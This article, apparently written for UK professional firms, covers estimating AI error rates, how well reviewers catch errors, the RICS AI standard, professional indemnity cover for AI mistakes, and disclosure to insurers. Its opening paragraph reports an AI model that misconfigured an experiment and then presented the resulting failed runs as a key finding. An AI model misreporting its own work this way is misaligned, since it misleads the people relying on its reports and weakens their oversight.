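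In an earlier round in October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both met 65% of Epoch's requirements on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In that round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who read only the finished report could easily miss this error, because the result was clear and had data behind it. They would have to look at the failed runs to see that the result was worthless.

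The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compares AI with paid freelancers on projects that include architecture and data analysis. Human judges rated Claude Fable 5's work as at least as good as the freelancer's on 15.8% of projects. When the test began, the best AI's score was 2.5%. Because scores are changing quickly, a firm that records an error rate should also record the date and the model.

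### From test scores to a firm's own error rate

None of these scores can replace the 2% in the invented example. The best model failed on 44% of the legal research questions. If a firm therefore assumed that 44% of its 5,000 documents had material errors, the calculation would predict 11 claims a year costing £880,000, even with reviewers catching 90% of the errors. Firms that have used AI for two or three years would have noticed that many claims. The researchers chose difficult questions, and an incomplete answer need not cause a client any loss. Experts also disagree about what counts as wrong. The attorneys who graded a sample of answers for Drozdov and colleagues agreed on 83.4% of individual points.

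A firm would do better to measure its own error rate. It could take a random sample of 300 AI drafts, saved before anyone corrected them, and have a competent person redo the important parts from the original sources. If six contain material errors, the estimate is 2%, and the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 4.3%. With the other invented figures unchanged, the annual cost would be between £14,000 and £86,000. This range is wide, but it comes from the firm's own work. A sample of files from before the firm used AI would give a rate for comparison.

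The sample should cover ordinary work and the areas where AI is likely to be weak. In the study by Drozdov and colleagues, the pass rate was 20.4% for questions that involved reconciling conflicting authorities and 29.9% for other questions. Changes in the law are a less certain weakness. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that confident errors about Indian law reached 31.7%, and that recent amendments to statutes caused particular trouble. The error in the earlier tax example was of this kind. But in Legal Research Bench, models did about as well on questions about whether a rule was still in force as they did overall. They could search for the current law, which may explain the difference.

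### How many errors do reviewers catch?

There is much less evidence on how well lawyers and accountants review AI work than on how well AI drafts it, and some of the most striking results on review come from medicine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The researchers had made the suggestions wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

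If the invented firm's reviewers caught only 45.5% of errors, about 55 would reach clients each year and the expected cost would be £218,000. Professional reviewers may well do better, because a radiologist has to interpret an ambiguous image, while an accountant who doubts a tax rule can look it up. But the radiologists met a wrong suggestion in nearly a third of cases, and a reviewer who finds one error in 50 documents has more reason to relax. The experiment is good evidence that experience helps but doesn't solve the problem. Its percentages don't apply to a law firm.

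People also rely too much on other people. The same paper describes a study by Gaube and colleagues, who gave readers advice written entirely by humans but labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice made the readers less accurate whichever label it had. A partner approving a trainee's confident draft may therefore face much the same problem as one approving a chatbot's. This is another reason to measure what share of errors review catches in ordinary work before blaming AI.

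Telling people to check AI work is not enough. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can become a formality, or can make a reviewer more attached to an initial view that was wrong. A well-written explanation from the AI doesn't prove its answer is right, since the explanation can also contain unsupported claims. Researchers have tested "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept an answer, for instance by writing down their own first. It can reduce over-reliance on AI, but it takes time and may not work as well in accounting.

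Seeing AI make mistakes seems to make people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* reports a survey of 380 Indian law students in which those who had seen invented citations said they checked more often. The students were describing their own habits, so this is weak evidence, but showing new staff real errors from the firm's own files takes almost no effort.

A firm can estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known mistakes in drafts. It tells staff about the exercise in advance, plants 50 mistakes over a few months, and removes any that reviewers miss before the drafts go out. If reviewers catch 40, the estimate is 80% and the true rate is probably between 66% and 90%. The planted mistakes should resemble the ones the firm found in its sample of drafts, because using only errors that are easier to spot, such as fake case names, would inflate the estimate.

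### The last two numbers

The share of missed errors that become claims is the hardest input to find. Insurers' claims records can't supply it, and a firm rarely hears about a mistake that did no harm. It is sensible to work with a range, because the £40,000 would fall to £8,000 if the share were 1% rather than 5%, and rise to £80,000 if it were 10%.

The average cost of a claim is easier to estimate, because a firm has its own claims history and its broker should have figures for similar firms. A small firm with two claims in ten years can't calculate a reliable average from those alone. It should also look at its largest matters, because an average of £80,000 doesn't reflect the risk of a £3m loss on one transaction.

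The firm can also check the estimate against its own claims history. If it has had one claim of any kind every four years, and the calculation predicts 1.5 AI claims a year, at least one input is probably too high. Because claims arrive late, this check only catches estimates that are far too high and can't confirm that a low one is right.

### Matching the check to the error

To catch invented or misused authorities, someone has to open each source and read the relevant passage. This check fails when the reviewer confirms that a case exists but doesn't read it, or asks another AI tool whether it is real. The error that gets through is a genuine case cited for a point it doesn't support. A firm can make the check easier to audit by requiring a paragraph number for every citation and looking up a few at random.

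To catch wrong figures, a reviewer has to recalculate them from the client's original documents. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) mentions a Turkish enforcement office that preferred an AI model's rent calculation to undisputed documents. Recalculation fails when the reviewer repeats the AI's assumptions. In the earlier tax example, a colleague who multiplied the £1m gain by 18% would have confirmed the £180,000 bill, because the arithmetic was right even though the relief didn't apply. A working paper that takes its inputs from the AI draft instead of the client's records or HMRC's guidance is a warning sign.

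Catching omissions takes a second reviewer who knows the subject, because checking what is on the page won't reveal a missing clause. Before reading the document, the reviewer should list the main points it has to cover. They also need to know that AI was involved, which the senior lawyers in Cork v Smith didn't know. A tired or hurried reviewer tends to approve whatever reads well. Signs of this are approvals within minutes, hardly any comments, and failure to catch deliberately planted errors. A third reviewer may not help if each reviewer assumes another has checked properly.

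A firm needs records of AI use to count its AI-assisted documents and to find other letters that might contain the same mistake, although the records don't catch errors themselves. A useful record names the tool and version, the task, the person who checked the output and the sources they used. Staff may not bother to fill it in, or may forget that AI is built into their ordinary software. If the firm's records list 50 uses in a month and the supplier's logs show 500, the records are too incomplete to rely on.

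A list of approved tools addresses errors caused by unsuitable products, and the spread in hallucination rates suggests that the choice of product matters a lot. The list fails when staff find the approved tool slow and use a public chatbot on their phones instead. Unfamiliar phrasing or expense claims may reveal this. The list can also go out of date even if staff follow it, because suppliers change the model behind a product. A firm could keep 30 past questions with known correct answers and rerun them after each update. A large drop in accuracy would be obvious, but a small one would be hard to distinguish from chance.

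### The surveyors' standard

Surveyors already have to do much of this. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out a mandatory standard for the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), which took effect worldwide on 9 March 2026. The standard applies when AI output has a material impact on a surveying service, such as when AI summarises documents that a surveyor relies on for a report or recommends which part of a building to inspect for a fault.

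Before using such a system, a firm must assess in writing whether AI is the right tool. It must keep a register of its AI systems that lists each one's purpose, date of first use and next review date. It must also keep a separate register of risks such as bias and wrong output, and the people responsible for AI must update it at least every quarter. When buying a system, the firm must ask the supplier in writing about matters including the training data and the supplier's liability, and record any risks that arise from missing answers.

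The surveyor must then decide whether each output is reliable and record the assumptions, any concerns and the reasons for them, whether those concerns could be reduced, and whether the output is fit for its purpose. A named, qualified surveyor must make or supervise this decision and accept responsibility for using the output. If the output isn't fit to use, the firm must tell the client in writing. The firm must also tell clients in writing, before the work starts, when and why it will use AI. The terms of engagement must explain how to complain, whether the client can opt out, and the extent of the firm's PI cover for AI if that information is available.

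RICS expects courts to take its standards into account, so a missing record could hurt a surveyor defending a negligence claim. The law firm CMS sees consequences for PI insurers and brokers too (*RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors*, 2026). The RICS standard is much more specific about paperwork than the SRA's August notice to solicitors. Other professions could adopt the register and the named reviewer without waiting for their own regulators.

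The written decision is the part most likely to become a formality, because a surveyor who has to complete one for every report may start pasting in the same concerns. A firm that finds 200 identical forms should assume that nobody has been making the decision. RICS allows a firm that automates its outputs, or produces very large numbers of them, to check random samples at regular intervals instead of writing a decision for each.

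The standard doesn't specify a size for those samples. If 2% of outputs contain a material error, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none (0.98 to the power of 50). The firm would need to check about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

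## Whether the policy covers an AI error

If an AI error gets past the reviewer and costs a client money, the firm needs to know whether its PI policy will pay. Searching the document for "artificial intelligence" won't settle this, because a policy can cover an AI error without mentioning AI, or exclude one through a clause about computers. It is better to read the policy in the order in which a claims handler would apply it:

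1. The services it insures.
2. The kind of liability it covers.
3. The exclusions, especially any for AI, cyber events, contractual liability and fines.
4. The limit, the excess and the aggregation clause, which determines when several claims count as one.

Endorsements, the amendments that insurers usually attach at the end of a policy, can change any of these. The US law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may also reduce cover without a conspicuous AI exclusion, by revising standard forms and narrowing definitions. The whole policy is therefore worth comparing with last year's at renewal.

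### Services and liability

A PI policy covers the work it describes, often under a heading such as "professional business". If an accounting firm's policy describes tax and audit work, it may not cover selling software. This matters because the largest accounting firms now build AI platforms and license them to clients, according to *The impact of artificial intelligence on the international E&O market*. The Lloyd's Market Association's international PI committee wrote this September 2025 paper for underwriters. The paper says it is untested whether a firm's own generative AI system is a professional service or a product, and suggests that product liability insurance might suit some of these claims better.

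The next clause to check describes the firm's liability. Solicitors' policies must cover "civil liability", which includes negligence, breach of contract and other legal grounds for a claim. Lockton notes that policies in some other professions may cover only negligent acts or omissions.

Even the narrower wording should cover a typical AI error. In the earlier tax example, the client's claim is that the accountant failed to check the AI tool's answer, and a negligence policy covers that kind of carelessness. The policy doesn't need to mention AI, just as it doesn't need to mention calculators or trainees. The Lloyd's Market Association also says that wordings based on liability do not distinguish between claims that involve generative AI and those that don't.

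Under English law, if a loss has two effective causes, and the policy covers one and doesn't mention the other, the insurer normally has to pay. If the policy excludes one of them, the insurer normally doesn't have to pay. The tax claim arguably has two such causes: the tool's wrong answer and the accountant's failure to check it. Adding an AI exclusion could therefore leave the firm uninsured for this claim, even though the accountant was plainly careless.

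Negligence wording is a bigger problem when a firm has promised a result. A consultant who guarantees every figure in a report is liable for a wrong one even if they checked it with reasonable care, so the claim may not involve any negligence for the policy to cover. A civil liability policy might cover the claim, but many policies exclude liability that exists only because the firm accepted it in a contract. A firm should check that exclusion before it guarantees the accuracy of AI output or promises a client that it won't use AI.

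### Silent AI cover and where it can fail

If a policy neither includes nor excludes losses involving AI, any cover it may provide for them is known as silent AI cover. Wilhelm (2025), in *Silent AI cover*, warned insurers that it could leave them with large unexpected losses, but noted that they might argue a claim falls outside the policy. RSA's warning about unpriced exposure, in Insurance Post's *Professional indemnity insurers unable to price for genAI exposure*, gives some support to the view that cover exists, because an insurer isn't exposed to losses its policies don't cover.

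In September 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers had still not addressed AI in their wordings, and that the market was split and had no clear standard. The report was for American brokers, but a UK firm whose policy doesn't mention AI has the same practical problem, which is that nobody has to say what the policy means until there is a claim.

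Disputes are most likely when an AI system deals with the client directly. Suppose a chatbot on a surveying firm's website tells a homeowner that a crack in a wall is harmless. The homeowner does nothing, and a repair that would have cost £10,000 ends up costing £70,000. The insurer might argue that the chatbot was a marketing tool and not part of the firm's surveying services. It might also say that no surveyor made a mistake, or that the claim falls under an exclusion for computer failures.

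Law360's *AI chatbot liability gaps in UK professional indemnity and cyber insurance* (2025) reported that PI policies typically won't pay when the AI system itself gives a customer the wrong information, and that lawyers blamed standard exclusions that insurers had introduced to limit cyber losses. Richard Breavington, a partner at the law firm Reynolds Porter Chamberlain, warned that firms could be liable for AI errors and unable to recover the full cost.

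That is a sensible starting assumption for a consultant or surveyor who hasn't asked, but it is too sweeping as a rule for every profession, because solicitors' and accountants' compulsory policies restrict those exclusions. The argument that no person made a mistake is weaker. Someone decided to put the chatbot online, and if they didn't test it first, that decision may be the negligent act. Wilhelm expects insurers to look for this kind of human error by asking about the processes around an AI tool.

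### What happened to silent cyber cover

Insurers faced a similar problem with cyber attacks. They had sold property and liability policies that didn't mention cyber losses, then received claims for them. According to Law360, regulators became alarmed in 2019, when they found that loose wording in standard commercial property policies was accidentally giving businesses cyber cover. Insurers responded with clauses that expressly included or excluded cyber losses, and the professional bodies had to decide which clauses to allow in their members' compulsory cover.

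Insurers wanted the SRA's new clause to reduce solicitors' cover, according to Legal Futures' *SRA approves cyber-losses clause despite insurer concerns*, but the SRA kept the protection for clients. The accountants' institutes also resisted insurers. ICAEW's *Consultation results changes to minimum approved policy wording* explains that they kept cover for clients' claims with a cyber cause and, from September 2021, applied the new exclusions only to the firm's own losses.

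Surveyors kept some cyber cover for longer, but the RICS minimum wording has included a broad exclusion for cyber and data protection losses since 1 July 2025, according to Howden's *2025 RICS Minimum PI Terms & Conditions Changes* (2025). Howden says some firms had chosen to rely on the earlier cover.

The same thing could happen to silent AI cover, and it would matter more because PI insurance works on a claims-made basis. In the earlier example, an engineer's 2026 report leads to a claim in 2030. If the insurer added an AI exclusion in 2028, it could refuse to pay, even though the policy was silent on AI when the engineer did the work. A firm that is happy with its current wording therefore has to keep it at every renewal for as long as claims about the old work can arrive.

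### How cyber clauses treat AI

In 2024 the Lloyd's Market Association reviewed how its model cyber clauses might apply to AI losses, and it later updated the review to include clauses published up to November 2025. The association treated AI as a kind of software, which brings it within the definition of "Computer System" that many of the clauses share. That definition covers hardware, software, cloud services and "any associated input, output, data storage device", so an insurer could argue that it includes a chatbot's answer.

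The Lloyd's Market Association then rated the potential AI exposure under each clause. Its *Potential for AI (cyber) exposure in LMA model cyber clauses* (2026) lists the following ratings for the errors and omissions insurance clauses.

| Insurer's potential AI exposure | What the clause does | Clause numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Fully excludes cyber risks | LMA5496, LMA5498 |
| Medium | Excludes cyber risks but restores some cover, or confirms cover with a restriction | LMA5479A, LMA5497A, LMA5531 |
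| High | Confirms cyber cover, subject to the rest of the policy | LMA5477A, LMA5478A |

These ratings are from the insurer's point of view, so a "low" rating is bad for the firm. A broker can find the clause number in the policy and look up its rating in a minute or two. A PI policy might instead contain one of the generic clauses for any class of business, LMA5520 to LMA5524, listed in the Lloyd's Market Association's *Published LMA Model Cyber Clauses* (2026).

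A low rating doesn't prove that the insurer can refuse an AI claim. The association sorted the clauses by type and warned that actual cover depends on the wording and the facts. Even if AI counts as software and so falls within the definition, the exclusion applies only if the event it describes has also happened.

Many cyber clauses refer to a "cyber act", which the SRA defines as an unauthorised, malicious or criminal act involving a computer system. A wrong answer from an accountant's licensed AI tool is not such an act. A clause may also exclude the "partial or total failure" of a computer system. The insurer could argue that a tool failed when it gave the wrong tax rule, and the firm could reply that the tool was working normally and a wrong answer is not a breakdown. The firm probably has the better argument, since people don't usually say that a search engine has failed when it returns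 an unreliable page, but settling the point before buying the policy would be safer.

The broadest clauses exclude losses connected with any use of a computer. Taken literally, they would exclude losses from nearly all modern professional work, including a negligent letter typed by a solicitor. The Lloyd's Market Association accepts in its errors and omissions paper that a broad cyber exclusion may be ineffective if the software was only incidental to the professional service. This helps a firm that uses AI to draft letters more than one whose main service is automated valuation.

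The association also suggests that an underwriter might cover a person's failure to spot an AI error but leave problems with the firm's systems to a cyber policy. This distinction would be hard to apply because, in most of the cases described earlier, an AI tool produced something false and a professional failed to check it, so the same loss involved both kinds of failure. A cyber policy that covers only hacking, outages and lost data may not pay for such a loss.

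### AI exclusions in 2025 and 2026

An absolute AI exclusion removes cover for any claim that involves AI. In *AI and Policy Wordings*, Hopkins (2026) presented one to a Lloyd's Market Association forum in April. It excludes claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. It then lists many examples, including AI-generated content, poor staff training on AI, services "incorporating Artificial Intelligence" and promises made by a chatbot.

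This exclusion would leave the accountant in the tax example without cover. It could also catch a firm that never uses AI, because it applies to AI use by any "person or entity", and one of its examples is failing to detect content that someone else created with AI. In Al-Haroun, a solicitor relied on research that his client had done with public AI tools. A firm with this exclusion might have no cover for that mistake, or for trusting a contractor's report that turned out to be AI-written.

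The word "alleged" makes the clause even broader. In Ayinde, people suspected that AI had invented the cases, but nobody proved it. An insurer using this wording might refuse a similar claim because the client alleged that the lawyer used AI, even if the lawyer denied it.

Cover also depends on how the policy defines AI. Hopkins offers a specimen definition that includes any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". It closely follows the definition in the EU's AI Act but omits the references to autonomy and to systems that adapt after deployment. Under the specimen definition, an email spam filter or a statistical property valuation could count as AI. A stamp duty calculator that only applies fixed rules probably wouldn't, because it doesn't infer anything. But it might under another definition Hopkins quotes, from guidance for judges, which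 covers computers that do tasks "normally requiring human intelligence". A firm that can't get an AI exclusion removed could ask for a narrower definition, such as one limited to generative AI.

Hopkins does not attribute the exclusion to any insurer. The exclusion refers to federal and state law and to what a company has disclosed about AI, which suggests that it began in American directors and officers (D&O) cover. According to Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan of the law firm Slaughter and May, the insurer W.R. Berkley has applied absolute exclusions to D&O, errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability policies, the last of which cover people who manage pension and benefit plans. Hamilton has an exclusion for generative AI only, according to AI Standard of Care's *AI insurance coverage*, but the website is anonymous, so a broker should confirm the wording with Hamilton before relying on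 it.

Lucas (2026) reported in November, in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, that AI exclusions are spreading through errors and omissions policies in the US. Fenwick describes similar changes in cyber, technology errors and omissions, D&O and employment practices policies. Because insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, a business could have four policies and find that none covers a particular AI loss.

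There is much less evidence of absolute AI exclusions in UK professional indemnity policies. But London underwriters have now seen a draft exclusion they could use, and Lloyd's insurers cover many UK firms. A firm should therefore check for an absolute exclusion at each renewal, even if its broker has never seen one.

### American general liability forms

Articles about AI exclusions often mention CG 40 47, an American form that has little to do with professional indemnity. It is an endorsement to commercial general liability insurance, which mainly covers injury and property damage and is closer to UK public liability insurance than to professional indemnity. Agent Liability EU's *AI policy exclusions* describes it as excluding claims that a court can trace to generative AI, such as a physical injury caused by an AI-controlled system. The site reports that several US insurers, which it does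 not name, filed the form with state regulators in early 2026.

A UK accountant can't tell anything about their PI policy from the number of American insurers that have adopted this form. The form could matter to a professional firm with an American office, which would need to check that office's general liability policy separately.

### Which professions' minimum terms restrict exclusions

Solicitors in England and Wales have the strongest protection. The SRA sets out the only exclusions that insurers may include in solicitors' compulsory cover, and AI is not among them, so an insurer can't add an absolute AI exclusion. For example, a Lloyd's syndicate belonging to W.R. Berkley is one of the insurers on the law firm Blake Morgan's compulsory policy for 2025/26, according to Marsh's *Certificate of Qualifying Insurance*. Berkley has to follow the SRA's terms on that policy, whatever it excludes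 from others.

The SRA allows a cyber exclusion, but insurers can't use it to avoid paying for civil liability to clients. When the SRA sent the clause to the Legal Services Board, which oversees legal regulators, it said this protection applies where "automated technology has been utilised", and gave stamp duty calculators and auto-generated advice as examples. It left "automated technology" undefined because it expected chatbots and AI to develop. The clause doesn't mention AI, but the SRA's explanation gives solicitors' cover for AI errors more explicit support than the wording alone does.

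In 2025 the SRA went further than accepting AI as a tool and authorised Garfield.Law, an AI-based firm that helps small businesses recover debts. It first satisfied itself about the firm's insurance, among other things. Named solicitors are accountable for what the system produces.

Some costs of an AI error still fall outside solicitors' compulsory cover. The SRA allows insurers to exclude fines, the costs of a regulator investigating a solicitor's conduct, and fee refunds ordered by the Legal Ombudsman. Insurers can also exclude liability that a firm accepts in a contract for goods or services it uses. If a law firm promises to compensate its AI supplier for third-party claims, its PI insurer may not have to cover those payments.

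The compulsory terms apply only up to the required £2m or £3m for each claim. A law firm with £10m of cover also needs to read the policies for the upper layers, because their insurers may be free to exclude AI. If they do, a £5m claim over an AI-drafted contract could leave the firm to pay £2m or £3m itself.

Chartered accountants also have good protection. ICAEW's *The Institutes' minimum approved policy wording effective from 1 September 2021* covers "any civil liability" in connection with professional business. Insurers may use their own forms, but ICAEW requires a "difference in conditions" clause, under which its minimum wording overrides any term less favourable to the firm. The clause applies even if the insurer omits it. An AI exclusion in the insurer's form should therefore not affect the compulsory cover, unless ICAEW changes the minimum wording to allow one.

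Accountants have the same difficulty with upper layers. Howden's *New Restrictions on ICAEW Minimum Terms* explains that, above the minimum cover, insurers have used the much broader model exclusions from the Lloyd's Market Association and the International Underwriting Association. These exclusions can remove cover for clients' claims as well as the firm's own losses.

Surveyors have less certainty. Their new cyber exclusion also comes from the International Underwriting Association. Howden calls it a full exclusion of cyber and data protection losses, but the SRA examined the association's model clause in 2021 and read it as restoring some cover for problems with a firm's own software. Terms can also vary. AXA's *RICS-compliant cover for property professionals* includes software in its definition of a computer system, but limits cyber acts to unauthorised, malicious or criminal ones. An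 ordinary AI mistake would not be a cyber act under that policy, though a surveyor would still have to check its other exclusions. Surveyors also need to know whether their policy covers AI errors for their terms of engagement, under the RICS standard on AI.

Architects have a minimum limit of £250,000 for each claim, but according to Lockton's comparison, the terms for their excess and defence costs depend on the individual policy. Many consultants have no professional body to set minimum terms, so an absolute AI exclusion would apply to them as written. These consultants have the most to gain from asking a broker to negotiate the wording.

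### Affirmative AI cover

Affirmative AI cover means the policy or an endorsement expressly covers specified AI losses. In the UK, Hiscox has rewritten its Technology Professional Indemnity policy to cover AI-related claims. Insurance Business' *Hiscox launches first affirmative AI liability cover in UK market* calls it the first UK policy to do so clearly. Hiscox designed the policy for technology businesses, so it would suit the company that sells a tax tool better than the accountants who use the tool.

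Some companies also sell separate AI policies. AI Standard of Care lists Munich Re and Armilla, and says Munich Re's aiSure covers losses from false or misleading information generated by AI. A firm considering such a policy should ask whether it covers claims by clients or only the firm's own losses, and whether it still pays if an employee failed to check the output. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) described standalone policies as still at an early stage, and cited one that covers an AI developer for algorithmic errors and copyright infringement. It also reported experiments with "parametric" cover, which pays a fixed sum when a specified AI failure occurs. This cover can pay quickly, but the fixed sum may be much less than the client's loss.

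Insurers are more likely to offer most firms an endorsement to their existing policy. Jia and colleagues found that these endorsements usually come with conditions or a sublimit, which is a lower limit for a particular kind of loss. Such an endorsement can leave a firm worse off than a policy that is silent on AI. Suppose a firm has a £2m limit, a £25,000 excess and a silent policy that would cover a £600,000 claim over AI advice. The insurer would pay £575,000. If the firm accepts an AI endorsement with a £250,000 sublimit, the insurer pays at most £250,000 and the firm pays at least £350,000.

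Conditions can be worse for a firm than sublimits. An insurer might agree to cover AI errors only if a qualified person has checked every output. Such checks are reasonable to expect, but claims often arise because somebody didn't do them. A firm should try to have the condition removed, or changed to require only that it maintain a reasonable review procedure.

More than 90% of the 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in the Geneva Association survey behind that report said they needed insurance for generative AI risks, and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Professional firms should first check what their existing policy covers. If a £20,000 PI policy already covers AI errors, paying an extra £2,000 buys only certainty about that cover. That could be worth the money for a consultant whose policy doesn't mention AI and has a cyber exclusion, but a small law firm with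 only compulsory cover would get little from it.

The most useful endorsement would be a short statement that the policy applies in the same way, and with the same limit, whether or not anyone used AI. If the insurer won't provide one, the broker can describe a specific case in writing, such as the tax letter or the surveyors' chatbot, and ask the insurer whether the policy would pay. An evasive reply is a good reason to get another quote.

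### When one AI error leads to many claims

If an AI tool repeats the same mistake for many clients, it can matter more whether the policy treats their claims as a single claim than whether it covers AI at all. The Lloyd's Market Association expects it to be difficult to decide whether such claims should be grouped.

Suppose a firm has a £2m limit for each claim, on top of a £25,000 excess. In one case, an AI tool puts the same mistake into 200 clients' tax returns, and each client loses £15,000. In another, a mistake in a standard contract costs 40 clients £100,000 each.

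| Claims | How the policy treats them | Insurer pays | Firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of £15,000 (£3m in total) | Separately | Nothing | £3m |
| 200 of £15,000 (£3m in total) | As one | £2m | £1m |
| 40 of £100,000 (£4m in total) | Separately | £3m | £1m |
| 40 of £100,000 (£4m in total) | As one | £2m | £2m |

If the 200 claims count as separate, each is below the excess, so a firm with a £2m policy pays the whole £3m. If they count as one, the insurer pays its £2m limit, and the firm pays a single £25,000 excess plus the remaining £975,000.

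With the larger claims, by contrast, the firm is better off if they count separately. It then pays 40 excesses of £25,000, or £1m, and the insurer pays £75,000 on each claim, or £3m. If they count as one claim, the firm pays only one excess, but the insurer pays at most £2m. For 40 equal claims, the break-even point is £75,000 each, where the insurer pays £2m either way. The firm is better off with a single combined claim below that amount and with separate claims above it.

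The insurer would pay £3m only if the limit applied to each claim. With a £2m limit for the whole year, it would pay only £2m for the 40 claims, even if they were separate. Solicitors' compulsory cover can't have an annual limit. Lockton's comparison lists the accountants' minimum as a limit both for any one claim and in total. But ICAEW increased its required limits in 2024, so accountants should check what their own policy provides.

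The aggregation clause determines which calculation applies. The SRA lets insurers combine claims that arise from one act or omission, or from one series of related acts. They can also combine claims from "similar acts or omissions, in a series of related matters or transactions". In *AIG Europe v Woodman* (2017), the Supreme Court held that matters are "related" only if they are connected with each other and in some way fit together.

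Two hundred clients who receive the same wrong tax advice probably don't meet that test, because their tax returns are unrelated. Under a solicitor's policy, their claims would then be separate unless someone could trace them all to a single act. The firm might argue that this act was a partner's approval of a faulty template. The insurer might reply that the firm made a new mistake each time it sent the letter without checking it. With the 40 larger claims, the insurer would probably argue for a single act and the firm for separate mistakes.

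Other policies group claims more widely, for example when they share an "originating cause". A defect in an AI tool is a plausible originating cause of 200 wrong tax returns, so the claims over those returns are more likely to count as one. A firm should know which type of clause it has before it decides how large a limit to buy.

Firms can reduce the risk from small claims by negotiating the excess separately from the limit. The SRA allows a solicitor and an insurer to agree their own terms for combining claims under the excess. They might cap the firm's excess payments at £75,000 a year. With the 200 tax returns, the firm would pay the first five £15,000 claims and the insurer would pay the other 195, which total £2.925m, provided the limit still applied to each claim separately. For a firm that uses the same AI tool on hundreds of small jobs, such a cap could be worth more than a higher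 limit.

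## Telling the insurer about AI use and about mistakes

Even a well-worded policy may pay less than a firm expects if the firm described its AI use badly when it bought the cover, or reported a mistake too late.

### The duty at renewal

Under the Insurance Act 2015, a business must make a "fair presentation" of its risk before it buys or renews a policy. It has to disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to show a prudent insurer that it needs to ask more. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision on whether to offer cover and on what terms. Statements of fact must be substantially correct. The disclosure must also be reasonably clear and accessible, so a 60-page AI policy with no summary could fall short, as could a single cryptic line.

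The law treats a firm as knowing whatever its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know. The firm also ought to know whatever a reasonable search would reveal, so partners who have never asked their staff about chatbots can't safely tell an insurer that nobody uses one. If the partners suspect that someone does but deliberately avoid checking, the law treats them as knowing it.

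Unless the insurer asks, a firm doesn't need to mention common knowledge, such as the fact that many accountants now use AI. But an insurer wouldn't know that a particular firm's website has a chatbot that answers tax questions.

Proposal forms are getting shorter, but firms still have the same duty to disclose. Howden's *1 April 2026 solicitors' PII renewal review* (2026) reports that most insurers accepted a short declaration in place of a full proposal form, although they typically want the full form every three years. Some forms also include a catch-all question. Pen Underwriting's *Professional indemnity cover for solicitors 2026/2027 proposal form*, for example, requires firms to say whether there is any other material information. A firm should add a paragraph on AI even if its insurer hasn't asked about it.

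### What insurers ask about AI

When a New Zealand law firm visited its London PI insurers in October 2025, they all wanted to talk about AI, according to MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *AI risks* (2025). On the firm's previous visit, they had concentrated on cyber risk. The insurers mainly wanted to know whether professionals check AI output before relying on it, and whether they put confidential client data into tools they don't control.

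The questions on British forms are similar. Howden says underwriters ask solicitors how they use AI in each area of practice, what policies govern it and whether staff have had training. Gallagher's *AI in law firms* (2026) adds questions about how the firm chose the tool and how closely it read the supplier's terms. Browne Jacobson suggests that insurers could ask accountants how they make sure a tool applies current tax law, and construction firms whether it can recognise materials that are safe separately but not together.

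Browne Jacobson also advise insurers to ask about liability clauses in AI suppliers' contracts. One reason is that a common exclusion in PI policies can remove cover where the firm has signed away some of its right to recover a loss from someone else. A firm could trigger this exclusion just by accepting an AI supplier's usual limit on liability. An insurer that doesn't intend this can fix it with an endorsement, and a firm should ask for one. The SRA does not allow this exclusion in solicitors' compulsory cover.

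Brokers say the questions are fairly gentle. Lockton's Marc Rowson told Shahid that the insurers who ask about AI want a summary of its use, not a forensic account. He also told the Law Gazette that the vast majority of insurers are excited by AI and want firms to embrace it. But one law firm owner told the same paper they were amazed by how many AI questions were on the renewal form. Both accounts could be accurate, since each insurer writes its own form, but Rowson's firm sees many more forms because it handles about 1,600 law practices.

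Many firms would struggle to provide even a summary. At a Law Society conference on risk and compliance in spring 2026, 14% of delegates in one poll said AI was "allowed but largely unmanaged". In another session, almost half thought individual fee-earners were accountable for managing it. People who attend such conferences are probably more interested in risk than most, so these figures may understate the problem.

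### A weak answer and a better one

Suppose an accounting firm with 20 staff has to describe its use of AI. It could write: "We are experimenting with AI to improve efficiency. All output is carefully checked."

An underwriter can learn almost nothing about the work from this. Arjun Rohilla of the broker Paragon told the conference that insurers want clear answers instead of words like "experimenting". The second sentence is more dangerous because it makes a factual claim about every document. That claim is untrue if the partners know that staff sometimes skip the check.

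A better answer would be:

> Twelve of our staff use one licensed AI tool to draft tax letters and summarise client records. It drafted about 900 letters last year and has no direct contact with clients. A qualified accountant must check each tax rule against HMRC's guidance and each figure against the client's records, then sign the file. We sampled 100 letters in September and six had no signature. We rechecked those six, found no errors, and now hold back unsigned letters. The supplier does not train its models on our data and limits its liability to 12 months' fees. We ban public chatbots for client work, but two employees used one in June, without entering client names. All staff have had two hours' training. The managing partner is responsible for our AI policy, which we attach.

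This is still only a summary, but the missing signatures and the two employees belong in it because the partners know about both and an underwriter could reasonably care. A firm that measures its own error rate, as earlier sections suggest, will sometimes find problems it has to disclose. That isn't a good reason to stop measuring, because the firm can also show what it did about them.

Saying that the firm has banned AI may not reassure an insurer. Eloise Butterworth of the consultancy HiveRisk told the Law Gazette that insurers would worry more about such firms, because their staff are probably using AI without any controls. A firm that enforces its ban should explain how.

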